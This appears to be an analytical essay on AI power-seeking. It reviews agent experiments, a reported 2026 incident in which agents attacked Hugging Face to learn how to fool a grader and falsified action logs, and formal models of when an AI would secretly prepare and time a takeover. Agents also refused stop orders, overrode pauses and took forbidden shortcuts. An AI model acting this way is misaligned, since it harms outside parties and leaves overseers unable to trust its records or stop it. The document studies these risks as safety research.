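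Ten models tried each task three times under each of eight conditions, and took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in about 17% of their attempts and account for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate also differed greatly between conditions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the first and last counts in the table directly, and the rest follow from the totals and differences they give.

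| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 attempts |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut; official route works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Same, and someone is monitoring the agent | 6 (2.9%) |
| Same as the first, but success is critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Same as the first, but the stakes are critical and existential | 3 (1.4%) |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it helps | 17 (8.1%) |
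| Rules permit the shortcut, but it does not help | 1 (0.5%) |
| Rules forbid the shortcut; official route does not work | 37 (17.6%) |

In 18 of the 86 cases the agent had permission, so those cases were not overreach. Where the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 attempts (2%), which is close to the overall rate in SysAdmin.

In the two conditions where the shortcut was permitted, agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which suggests that they take shortcuts because they are useful and not just out of carelessness. This is a small-scale example of the kind of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. The shortcut served one assigned task, and the experiment did not test whether agents with very different final goals would all take it.

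### Agents that cannot finish honestly

Telling agents that success was critical made no difference, but removing the honest way to complete the task raised the rate ninefold. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other models review the 86 cases, and these confirmed 83 as shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of those, the agent had already tried the official procedure, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the limits. In one matched pair, two models had done everything permitted and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and said the finance department could reconcile the accounts later.

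SysAdmin reports a similar pattern, with models seeking power in 8.7% of cases when they needed 16 to 20 turns for a task, compared with 1.0% when they finished within five. Some of this difference may arise because a longer run gives a judge more actions to flag. But Grok 4 Fast, which had the lowest rate of power-seeking, tended to give up on hard tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition. Developers want agents that persist, and persistent agents are more likely to reach a point where they can continue only by breaking a rule.

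Small changes can make agents less likely to take the shortcut. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on three tasks, agents with no working official route took it in 13 of 18 attempts. This fell to 4 of 18 when the instructions included a reminder to report obstacles. It also fell to 4 of 18 when the instructions stated the specific rule, and when the agent had an approved way to record that it was stuck, though these samples are small.

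The July 2026 incident happened under the same kind of pressure. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Many of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198.

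METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some that were stuck found ways to communicate and get online. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from another such group, Redwood Research. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released publicly.

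What they seem to have wanted was a pass mark. Agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the targets, but they believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. METR used AI systems to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

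- 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts
- 66 wanted wider access to infrastructure or credentials
- 21 wanted to help other agents

OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but both accounts describe agents trying to cheat on a test. The agents also misunderstood the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so breaking into another company's systems did not improve their scores.

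Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it recognised the action as unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". SysAdmin and Instrumental Choices test agents one at a time, so we cannot infer from their low rates how agents will behave when one finds a way to break the rules and hundreds of others can read about it.

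### Resistance to being stopped

SysAdmin also tested whether models would stop when told to. During some tasks, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert ordering the model to abandon the work. The alert included a code that the model's instructions had given in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a resistance score of zero. Azarm and colleagues did not count these refusals in their power-seeking rates.

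The models that refused mostly said they doubted the alert was real. Opus reasoned that an attacker could have copied the code from its instructions and put it in an ordinary user message. The alert was genuine, but it arrived as a user message because the researchers had no way to send Claude a system message during a conversation. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of whether the model values its own goal or survival. They still matter to an operator, because the order to stop failed whatever the motive. Better training may not remove the problem. In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI is teaching its agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, and an agent that becomes too distrustful could reject a real order to stop.

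The evidence of self-preservation in SysAdmin is weaker than the label suggests. In two of the four conditions, the instructions warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. Opus often responded by repairing earlier tasks, and openly said why. The judge counted this as self-preservation, but raising the pass rate was also what the instructions required. Across all seven models, the threat alone did not increase power-seeking. Before correction, the rate was 1.0% with only the threat and 2.0% without it.

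Some earlier experiments found that models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to keep working on simple maths problems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that a later analysis traced much of this to unclear instructions about which order took priority. In their own tests, agents sometimes overrode a maintenance pause or tampered with the process for retiring a machine. These controls stood in the way of the assigned work, so resisting shutdown was a form of overreach. Such an agent could be hard to stop even if it has no interest in its own survival.

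In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments that might end their own runs, so that others could learn about the grader. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, and one concluded "Sacrifice rational". An agent that valued its own continuation above everything else would not have volunteered.

But agents that accept their own termination may still evade oversight. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents meant to deceive the automated grader, not people. But people rely on the same kind of record to find out what an agent did, so a technique developed to cheat a grader could also hide misconduct from them.

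### Long tasks and long goals

None of this evidence shows an agent pursuing control in order to keep it. In the closest case, OpenAI describes how some of the agents on the message board stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This looks like the general-purpose power Bostrom and Omohundro had in mind, since the agents often had no specific use for what they collected. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's summary gives no motive for that step, and it happened after the period METR investigated.

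Some of these agents worked for several days, but that alone doesn't show that they had long-term goals. The length of the tasks a model can complete is different from its goal horizon, which is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. A builder may spend two years on a house and not care what happens to it after the sale. A short task can also serve a distant goal, as when someone plants an acorn with the next century in mind.

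An agent can value later rewards as much as immediate ones (a discount factor γ of 1) and still gain nothing from keeping power after its task ends. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 steps to finish a task, and its only reward is 1 at the end if it passes. At step 9,000 it can seize a server that would raise its probability of passing from 50% to 60%. Seizing the server would increase its expected reward by 0.1, but keeping it after step 10,000 would add nothing, because no later reward depends on it. If the goal instead offered a reward at every step without end, keeping the server could be worth far more than passing the test.

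A model can complete a long task without giving much weight to distant rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 10,000 steps away has practically no weight, but a model could still finish the task if training had taught it to keep notes, work through a list and take a sensible next step each time. A model's choices between earlier and later benefits are therefore better evidence of its goal horizon than the length of the tasks it completes.

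The incident fits this distinction fairly well. The agents worked for days, but most of what they did served a test that would soon be over. However, some of them set up programs to send information to the board after their own runs had ended, knowing they would never see the result. They acted as if they cared about something beyond their own task, even if it was only the success of other agents in the same round of testing. They also passed notes and access to agents that started later, so a project could outlast every agent that worked on it.

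Like the AI whose contest ends on Friday, these agents did serious harm for a short-lived goal. They compromised Hugging Face's systems, apparently for little more than a passing score.

### Why the rates may mislead

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, and 10 of those contained no shortcut. One model reasoned, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Models may also have suspected a test without writing it down, in which case the true rates of shortcuts would be higher.

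Test awareness can also make behaviour worse, because a model that takes a scenario for a game may break rules it would respect elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested, and they kept going because of their theories about the grader. But some of them noted that Hugging Face was an outside company that nobody had authorised them to touch, so they did not think the whole situation was pretend.

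Artificial scenarios can also bias the results in either direction. In SysAdmin, an agent had at most ten short tasks in which to benefit from extra power, so it had little reason to acquire any. Azarm and colleagues suggest studying agents over days or weeks, when control gained early could be useful later. On the other hand, 37 of the 86 shortcuts in Instrumental Choices come from a condition in which the designers had made honest success impossible, and nobody knows how often agents face that situation in ordinary work.

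The conditions at OpenAI were unusual too. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days, and left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is good evidence that the incident rate would not carry over to ordinary use of ChatGPT, though OpenAI was measuring its own product. It is less reassuring about what happens inside AI companies, where the most capable models run first.

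Errors by the judges add more uncertainty. Azarm and colleagues tested whether their judge could recognise power-seeking by explicitly telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, but success on such blatant cases is weak evidence that it would notice subtle ones. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model was assessing itself.

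The human reviewers checked every flagged task but only a sample of the unflagged ones. They found no missed cases in the first 51, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%, higher than any model's estimated rate of power-seeking. They then checked more, without reporting how many, and assumed that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were harmless. The true rates could therefore be noticeably higher than the published ones, although Gemini's confusion about its task queue inflates its published rate.

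METR faced a harder version of the same problem because it had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warns that the resulting account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable.

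## How does an AI's patience decide whether and when it would seize control?

Carlsmith argues that an AI will seek power in the way that worries him only if it cares about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain the power and use it. An agent with ten minutes left to finish a coding task might benefit from breaking into extra computers, but it could run out of time before they helped. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had little use for control that lasted beyond their test.

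The condition sets no fixed number of years. Carlsmith expects that acquiring power on a large scale would usually take a fair amount of patience, but he adds that the horizon needed depends on how fast an AI can get the power and use it. If a takeover takes ten years, an AI that cares only about the next five gains nothing from it. A more capable AI with the same five-year horizon that could take over in two years would have three years left in which to benefit.

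### How patience changes what counts as power

In the formula that Turner and colleagues use for power, an agent's power depends on its discount factor γ as well as on its position. Suppose an agent can go to a fairground or to a railway station. At the fairground it can pick any of three rides, each lasting one step, but all of them let it out into the same car park, where it stays for good. At the station it has to spend one step on the platform, and can then settle in any one of three towns. If each place carries a random reward between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and a single one averages 1/2, so:

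Power at the fairground = (1 − γ) × 3/4 + γ × 1/2

Power at the station = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4

At γ = 0.1 the fairground has a power of 0.725 and the station 0.525. At γ = 0.9 the fairground has 0.525 and the station 0.725. Only the agent's patience accounts for the reversal, because its abilities and surroundings are the same in both cases.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis, shows the same kind of reversal in a diagram. Turner suggests that short-sighted agents might tend to collect short-term power and very patient ones long-term power. If each move has only one possible result and the discount factor γ is 0, the most powerful position is the one from which the agent can reach the most states in one move. As γ approaches 1, the ranking of positions eventually stops changing, and power depends on how many lasting outcomes the agent can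 still reach.

Much of the tendency to avoid shutdown therefore comes from patience. In the earlier case with four lasting outcomes, a very patient agent accepted shutdown a quarter of the time. A completely short-sighted agent would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for staying on one more moment, so with random rewards it would accept shutdown half the time. Turner proves that in environments without chance, and under some further conditions, instrumental convergence can occur only if some goal's best policy changes with γ.

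A perfectly patient agent (γ = 1) is also less alarming than one might expect. If it can always get from any position to any other, every position gives it the same power. It loses nothing from a setback it can reverse, so it could put up with years of obedience. But it has reason to avoid anything that permanently closes off outcomes, such as being destroyed. Turner also shows that such an agent can never expect an action to increase its power, because the measure of power already counts everything it could eventually reach. By this measure, an AI with a reliable route to world domination already has as much power as it would after taking over, provided nobody closes the route.

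To support the conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources, Turner informally compares the final outcomes an agent can reach with $1,000 and two months to those it can reach with $1,000,000 and two years. The second set is surely larger, but the agent has more time as well as more money in that case, and only an agent that cares about outcomes two years away would value the difference.

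Whether a given γ is "near 1" depends on how long a step lasts. With daily steps, γ = 0.99 amounts to a discount rate of about 367% a year, which is very impatient. A rate of 62% a year corresponds to γ = 0.9983 with daily steps and 0.99993 with hourly ones.

### How impatient must an AI be to leave us alone?

A simple model shows roughly how much patience a takeover requires. The numbers are invented and only illustrate which quantities matter. Suppose an AI gets a steady benefit each year under present arrangements. It can attempt a takeover that takes T years and succeeds with probability p. Success permanently multiplies its yearly benefit by K, and failure leaves it with nothing. The AI discounts the future at a continuous rate of r per year and chooses the option with the higher expected value.

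If the AI has to give up its present benefit during the attempt, it swaps that benefit for an expected pK times as much, starting T years from now. The attempt is the better option when

pK × e^(−rT) > 1, which is the same as r < ln(pK)/T.

With p = 0.5, K = 1000 and T = 10, the threshold is ln(500)/10, or 62% a year. An AI that discounts at this rate values a benefit one year away at 54% of what it would be worth now, and a benefit ten years away at only 0.2%. It would still break even on a ten-year plan with a 50% chance of ruin, and any more patient AI would go ahead.

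The threshold depends on the logarithm of K, so the size of the prize affects it far less than the length of the attempt does. Raising K from a thousand to a million lifts the threshold only to 131%. With K at a thousand, the threshold is about 6% for a takeover that takes a century and 621% for one that takes a year.

Now suppose that the AI gives up nothing in the meantime. It does its job, collects its usual benefit and prepares in secret. The first T years are then the same whether it makes the attempt or not, and the discount rate shrinks what it hopes to win and what it stands to lose by the same proportion. The condition becomes

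pK > 1, at any discount rate.

This is an awkward result for anyone who hopes that impatience will make an AI safe, though impatience does still reduce the stakes. At a discount rate of 200% a year, the plan improves the AI's prospects by about one part in a million. Almost any cost that arrives early would outweigh so small a gain. In general, if the attempt costs a share c of the yearly benefit while it lasts, the AI goes ahead when r < ln((pK − 1 + c)/c)/T. With the same p, K and T as before:

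| Share of present benefit given up during the attempt | The AI attempts a takeover if its discount rate is below |
|---|---|
| All of it | 62% a year |
| 10% | 85% a year |
| 1% | 108% a year |
| None | No limit |

The risk of being caught early has a similar effect. If the AI gives up nothing to prepare, but a failed attempt is discovered after five years while a successful one takes ten, the loss comes first and the threshold is 138%. Impatience therefore deters an AI only to the extent that its losses would come before its gains.

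The AI's scruples can be a deterrent of this kind. Carlsmith separates an AI's "inhibition", its dislike of what it would have to do to gain power, from its "failure aversion", its dislike of trying and failing. Inhibition usually takes effect early, since the AI must lie or break into systems before it gains anything. In the model, a dislike of deceit equal to 1% of the AI's yearly benefit is enough to stop a system that discounts at 120% a year. To stop one that discounts at 5%, the dislike would have to equal about 770 times its yearly benefit, every year. So a weak scruple that developers train into an AI could be quite effective if the AI is impatient but nearly useless if it is patient.

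The model also assumes that a thousand times the benefit is worth a thousand times as much to the AI, and that its only alternative to a takeover is to carry on as before. An AI that is risk-averse in resources, or that people can reward for cooperating, would need much better odds of success before attempting a takeover.

### Acting now or waiting

An AI that would gain from an attempt still has to decide when to act. If it waits, it may become more capable, and people may trust it with more. But its developers may also retrain it, replace it with a newer model or drop the project for commercial reasons, and another AI may seize control first. Its developers might hardly notice if further training replaced one strange goal with another, but judged by the first goal, nearly everything of value would be lost.

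Write p(t) for the chance of success if the AI acts at time t, and p′(t) for the speed at which that chance is rising. Let h be the hazard rate, which here is the yearly rate at which the AI loses its opportunity through retraining or replacement. Seen from today, acting at time t is worth p(t) × e^(−(h + r)t) of a certain and immediate success, so the AI gains by waiting for as long as

p′(t)/p(t) > h + r.

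The AI waits as long as its chance of success grows by a larger percentage per year than it loses to hazard and impatience together. For example, if p(t) = 1 − 0.9e^(−0.5t), with t in years, the AI's chance of success starts at 10% and rises to about 45% after one year and 80% after three.

| Hazard plus discount rate, per year | How long the AI waits | Chance of success when it acts |
|---|---|---|
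| 1 | 0.6 years | 33% |
| 0.3 | 1.75 years | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 years | 83% |
| 0.03 | 5.5 years | 94% |

At a combined rate of 4.5 or more, the AI acts at once, with a 10% chance of success. At a rate of exactly zero, it never acts, because waiting another year always improves its odds a little. A rate of zero is unrealistic, since every AI faces some risk of losing its chance, but this case shows that a very patient and secure AI could behave impeccably for a long time while still intending to take over.

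Hazard and impatience add to the rate in the same way, so a patient AI that expects to be replaced soon acts as early as an impatient one in a safe position. The difference matters to people because developers control much of the hazard. If the AI doesn't discount at all, the whole rate is hazard. At a rate of 0.3, it has a 59% chance of surviving the 1.75 years until it acts, and its overall chance of taking over is 37%. At 0.03, it waits longer but has an 85% chance of surviving until it acts, and its overall chance is 80%. Frequent retraining therefore makes the AI attempt a takeover sooner, but makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The attempt is also more likely to fail visibly, which would warn everyone else.

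The comparison makes frequent replacement look safer than it is if each new model comes out of the same training process with the same flaw. Each model then gets its own chance to seize control, and the risks add up.

An AI's patience also depends on what it expects its successor to want, because it may not mind being replaced by a system that shares most of its goals. If each replacement preserves a fraction s of what the AI cares about, the effective hazard is h × (1 − s). With h = 0.3 and s = 0.9, this is 0.03, and the AI waits five and a half years instead of less than two. Families of similar models could therefore be more patient than any single member has reason to be. Developers who keep a model's character stable across versions, which they have good reasons to do, would remove one of the pressures towards a premature attempt.

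All this assumes that p(t) is rising. But p(t) depends on the AI's abilities relative to those of people and other systems, so it may fall if defences improve faster than the AI does. An AI that foresees this gains nothing by waiting, so it will act immediately if the attempt is worthwhile now and otherwise give up the idea. The formula leaves out payments that continue for as long as the AI cooperates, which would give it a reason to wait.

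The model also assumes better judgement than the first dangerous systems may have. A system could be excellent at hacking and persuasion and still be poor at estimating its own odds, particularly as it would have had no practice at takeovers. Some such systems would probably move too early out of overconfidence, and others would wait too long. More capable systems would probably time their attempts better, and they are also the most likely to succeed. Carlsmith observes that much of the classic literature imagined an AI with such an overwhelming advantage that it hardly needed to think about failure. In this model, such an AI's p is already close to 1, so it has almost nothing to gain from waiting, and a slight risk of replacement is enough to make it move.

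### Would training make an AI patient?

Carlsmith doubts that companies have a strong commercial reason to build AI systems whose goals have no time limit. Many of the tasks they want done are short, and he thinks these are unlikely to give even a very competent agent a reason to acquire power on a large scale. Some are longer, such as helping a company grow over the next five years or managing someone's retirement savings.

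An AI may have reason to seize control even if it looks only five years ahead. Suppose it cares about its company's results, but only over the next five years, and a takeover attempt would take two years, during which it would get no results. If the attempt has even odds of success and failure would leave the AI with nothing, trying is worthwhile if controlling the world would improve its results in each remaining year by a factor of more than about 3.3, which seems very likely. Our protection in this case is the difficulty of taking over in two years and whatever else the AI cares about.

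Long horizons can also arise unintentionally. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns to be harmless and interprets this as minimising harm, including harm in the distant future. Developers also train their systems to respect the law and ordinary morality, neither of which has a time limit. An AI with the goal of minimising all harm for ever could have a strong reason to seize control, whereas a rule against causing harm itself would give it none. Both would lead to much the same behaviour in most training situations.

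Nor can developers settle the matter by choosing a low discount factor for training. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* contains a proof that, for any reward function at one discount factor, there is another reward function with exactly the same optimal policies at a different discount factor. The construction is simple. Let V(s) be what each state is worth to the patient agent. Then give an agent with a lower discount factor γ* the reward

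R′(s) = V(s) − γ* × (the highest expected V that the agent can reach in one step).

When γ* is close to 0, the second term almost vanishes, and the agent's reward at each step equals the long-term value of its position. The agent is then like a chess player who looks only one move ahead but judges positions as well as a grandmaster. Such a player will steer towards an endgame thirty moves away without thinking about it.

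Something similar could happen in training whenever supervisors score each step by how useful they expect it to be later. If they give high scores for gathering access and resources, a short-sighted AI will gather them just as a patient one would. This is partly reassuring, because the short-sighted AI pursues only the long-term advantages that its scores reward and has no distant aim of its own to protect. But it also means that we cannot infer an AI's discount factor from its behaviour unless we already know what it finds rewarding.

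### How patient are language models?

Researchers have begun to measure how language models choose between earlier and later benefits, mostly with questions designed for people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. People's answers to such questions usually fit a hyperbolic curve, on which a payment of A in D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now. A higher k means less patience.

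The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, which halves the value of a payment after 77 days. The language models had a k below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the human figure, so a payment would take at least 200 days to lose half its value. If the same discounting holds over ten years, a k of 0.005 leaves about 5% of the value, far more than the 0.2% left at the break-even rate in the first takeover model. If these results are taken at face value, the models would be patient enough to find a ten-year takeover worthwhile.

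There are good reasons to doubt the figures. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, one with 4 billion parameters became more biased towards the present, but one with 8 billion became more patient. Someone with stable time preferences should be more willing to wait when the reward for waiting is larger and less willing when the delay is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that the fitted choices of most models it tested, including several that reason before they answer, did not follow this pattern. A single discount rate therefore does not describe these models very well.

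Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models can take a deadline into account. The choice was between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. The money had to be useful by a deadline one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answers depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they compared, only leading commercial ones, including o3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by using a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

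This tests competence more than patience, but a takeover would require this kind of competence, among other things. A system that cannot tell whether a plan will succeed before its deadline cannot judge when to attempt a takeover. The leading models seem to have acquired this skill, at least for simple choices about money.

It is also unclear whose patience the questionnaires measure. *EconEvals* (2025) tells each model that it is choosing for a user, between $100 now and some other sum after a delay of one month to five years, and works out the interest rate that best fits its choices. In further trials the user specifies the rate, which separates a model's default patience from its ability to apply somebody else's. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a prompt could shift a model's choices towards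 the present or the future. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but adapted only partly to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for. The paper also found that the models that reasoned correctly about time leaned towards the future when they decided as an AI.

That last finding is the most relevant to an AI's own goal horizon, but preferring a larger payment later in a hypothetical choice is not the same as having long-term goals. A model may advise a saver to be patient while having no goals that extend beyond the conversation. To learn about its goal horizon, researchers would need to find something the model pursues without instruction, then test whether it accepts a real loss now to get more of that thing later.

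### Agents that disagree with their later selves

Hyperbolic discounting can lead an AI to keep postponing a takeover attempt that it plans to make. Suppose an AI values gains and losses D years away at 1/(1 + D) of their full worth. A takeover attempt would bring a loss of 1 unit at the start and an expected gain of 8 units ten years later. If the AI starts today, the gain is worth 8/11, or 0.73, which is less than the loss. If it plans to start in a year, the loss shrinks to 1/2 and the gain to 8/12, or 0.67, so the plan looks worthwhile. When the year is up, the AI faces the original choice again and still prefers to start a year later.

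An agent with a constant discount rate never gets into this position, because a delay shrinks the drawbacks and the benefits by the same proportion. The hyperbolic AI could postpone its takeover indefinitely. It fails one of Carlsmith's conditions for dangerous power-seeking, which is that an AI's later behaviour must be coherent enough to carry out the plan it has adopted.

An AI's tendency to put off seizing control offers little protection if the AI understands itself. Once it foresees that it will keep delaying, it has a reason to commit itself in advance, for instance by scheduling a program to start on a fixed date or by instructing a copy of itself that will not reconsider. Present systems can already do something similar, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident left programs to run after their own work had ended. An AI might also remove the inconsistency in its preferences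 that causes the delay. Omohundro expected self-modifying systems to do this, and the corrected system could have either a short horizon or a very long one.

### Keeping an AI short-sighted

If long horizons are dangerous, developers could try to build AI systems without them. The online post *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, whose author disclaims any expertise, applies a simple version of this idea to an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. The oracle's utility falls to zero after a certain date and stays there. A deception takes time to devise, carry out and pay off, so the oracle gains nothing from deceiving anyone if the date comes before the payoff. It might even warn people about long-term schemes it detects in other systems, since it has no use for such schemes itself.

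A cut-off of this kind protects better than a high discount rate. In the first takeover model, an AI that gave up nothing during the attempt would try at any discount rate, but it has no reason to try if its utility ends before the ten years are up. But the protection disappears quickly once the horizon extends past ten years. Even if the AI has to give up all its present benefit for ten years, a horizon of ten years and eight days makes the attempt worthwhile, because eight days of control are worth so much. Developers would have to be sure that no takeover could succeed within the horizon they set, and the time a takeover needs will shrink as AI systems become faster and more capable.

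The AI also has to know what time it is. The post suggests a tamper-proof clock, perhaps based on radioactive decay. If the AI's utility depends on the clock's reading and not on the actual date, stopping the clock would extend its horizon, so the AI would have a good reason to try. A short horizon also doesn't limit lasting damage, as the example of the AI whose contest ends on Friday shows. And if an impatient AI did gain control, its impatience could make it less willing to make the sacrifices needed to spare people.

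Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a more direct method, locating parts of Qwen3-4B that influence its choices between the short and the long term and adding a fixed pattern of activity there while the model was running. At the most effective setting, the odds of a long-term answer rose more than threefold, and the reverse pattern pushed answers towards the short term. Stronger settings spoiled the model's output. The researchers propose monitoring such internal signals in high-stakes uses and intervening if they drift. They tested only how one small model answers questions, and nobody has yet shown that the method changes how far ahead an AI's own goals reach.

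Carlsmith thinks people can probably get much valuable intellectual labour from AI systems that are not dangerous in his sense, including ones that care only about the near future. He also suggests splitting an agent's abilities among separate components, but points out that his conditions then apply to the combined agent. For example, a company could give a five-year project to a series of AI systems that each care about one day's work. If each leaves notes for the next, and each scores well by advancing the project, the systems together may pursue a distant goal that none of them has individually.

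The difficulty grows once AI systems help to design their successors. A patient AI has a reason to make sure its successors share its goals, but a short-sighted one doesn't, because it gets its reward for delivering the new system and doesn't care what that system does next year. It therefore won't conspire to pass on its goals, but it also won't try to keep its successors short-sighted. It will submit whichever design scores best this week, even if that design has a long horizon.

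Short-sightedness would then last only as long as people checked for it and insisted on it in every generation. If each generation had a 95% chance of inheriting it, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. If each had a 99% chance, it would have a 90% chance of surviving that long. A developer who wanted to check for it today would have little beyond questionnaires about money, and a system that had distant goals and understood the test could answer those however it liked.

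## Could trade or payment leave an AI with no reason to take over?

Developers have no reliable way to keep an AI short-sighted, but they could try to make rebelling less attractive to it. A misaligned AI has little to lose if it expects people to retrain it or switch it off once they discover its goals. Wages, trade or legal rights would give it something to lose, but it is an open question whether that would be enough to deter it.

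### The price of cooperation

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, begins with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and can always turn one more unit of resources into one more paperclip. Such an AI is risk-neutral in resources, meaning that it values twice the resources exactly twice as much. If it believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would be left with nothing if it failed, it values an attempt as much as a guarantee of half the universe. People would have to offer it more than half of everything to make it prefer a deal. An AI that received so much could soon seize the rest, and it would have good reason to doubt that people would ever pay.

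The paper proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that each further unit is worth less to them than the one before. For example, such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The suggested utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how risk-averse it is. Utility starts at 0 and rises towards a ceiling of 1. With α = 0.01, the AI gets a utility of 0.63 from $100, 0.98 from $394 and practically 1 from the whole universe.

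Suppose this AI gives a takeover a 50% chance of success and expects nothing if it fails. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5, so the AI prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51 = 1/51

x > ln(51)/0.01 ≈ $393.

The paper puts the figure at about $394. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much to it. A more patient AI is cheaper to employ because it gives more weight to later wages. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a cent a day would be enough. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within a year would need about a dollar a day, or a pension that continued after it was replaced.

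These sums are small because the AI's utility has an upper limit and gets close to it with relatively little wealth. Ordinary diminishing returns, without such a limit, reduce the required payment much less. The table shows the smallest offer that would deter a takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success, assuming for illustration that the universe is worth $10^30.

| How the AI values wealth w | Payment is certain | Payment has a 51% chance |
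|---|---|---|
| In proportion to w | 50% of everything | 98% of everything |
| As the square root of w | 25% of everything | 96% of everything |
| As the logarithm of 1 + w | $10^15 | 26% of everything |
| As 1 − e^(−0.01w) | $69 | $393 |

An AI could therefore be cautious by human standards, and its cooperation could still cost far more than anyone could pay. But developers don't have to hit α = 0.01 exactly. An AI with an α 10,000 times smaller is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, yet about $3.94 million would buy its cooperation in the same example. That is roughly $1,000 a day, which could be a bargain for superintelligent work. If α is too high, the AI may prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to working for a larger but less certain wage.

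The calculation also depends on who gets the money. Each copy of a model might care only about its own pay, so *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every copy.

### When no offer is enough

Write p for the chance that a takeover succeeds and q for the chance that people pay. If success brings an arbitrarily large fortune, the offer must satisfy

x > (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)).

The payment needed to leave the AI with no reason to take over grows without limit as q, the probability that it gets paid, falls towards p, the probability that a takeover succeeds. Once a takeover looks at least as likely to succeed as the payment is to arrive, no sum is enough, because a successful takeover gives the AI nearly the maximum utility and even an enormous payment can't give it more than the maximum.

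The same arithmetic applies to outsiders who try to hire the AI. If the AI thinks its developer is 51% likely to pay it $394, and a stranger is at most 50% likely to pay anything, it will stay with the developer however much the stranger offers. But a stranger it thought 60% likely to pay could hire it for about $180. Risk aversion therefore makes an AI loyal to whoever it trusts to pay, who may not be its developer.

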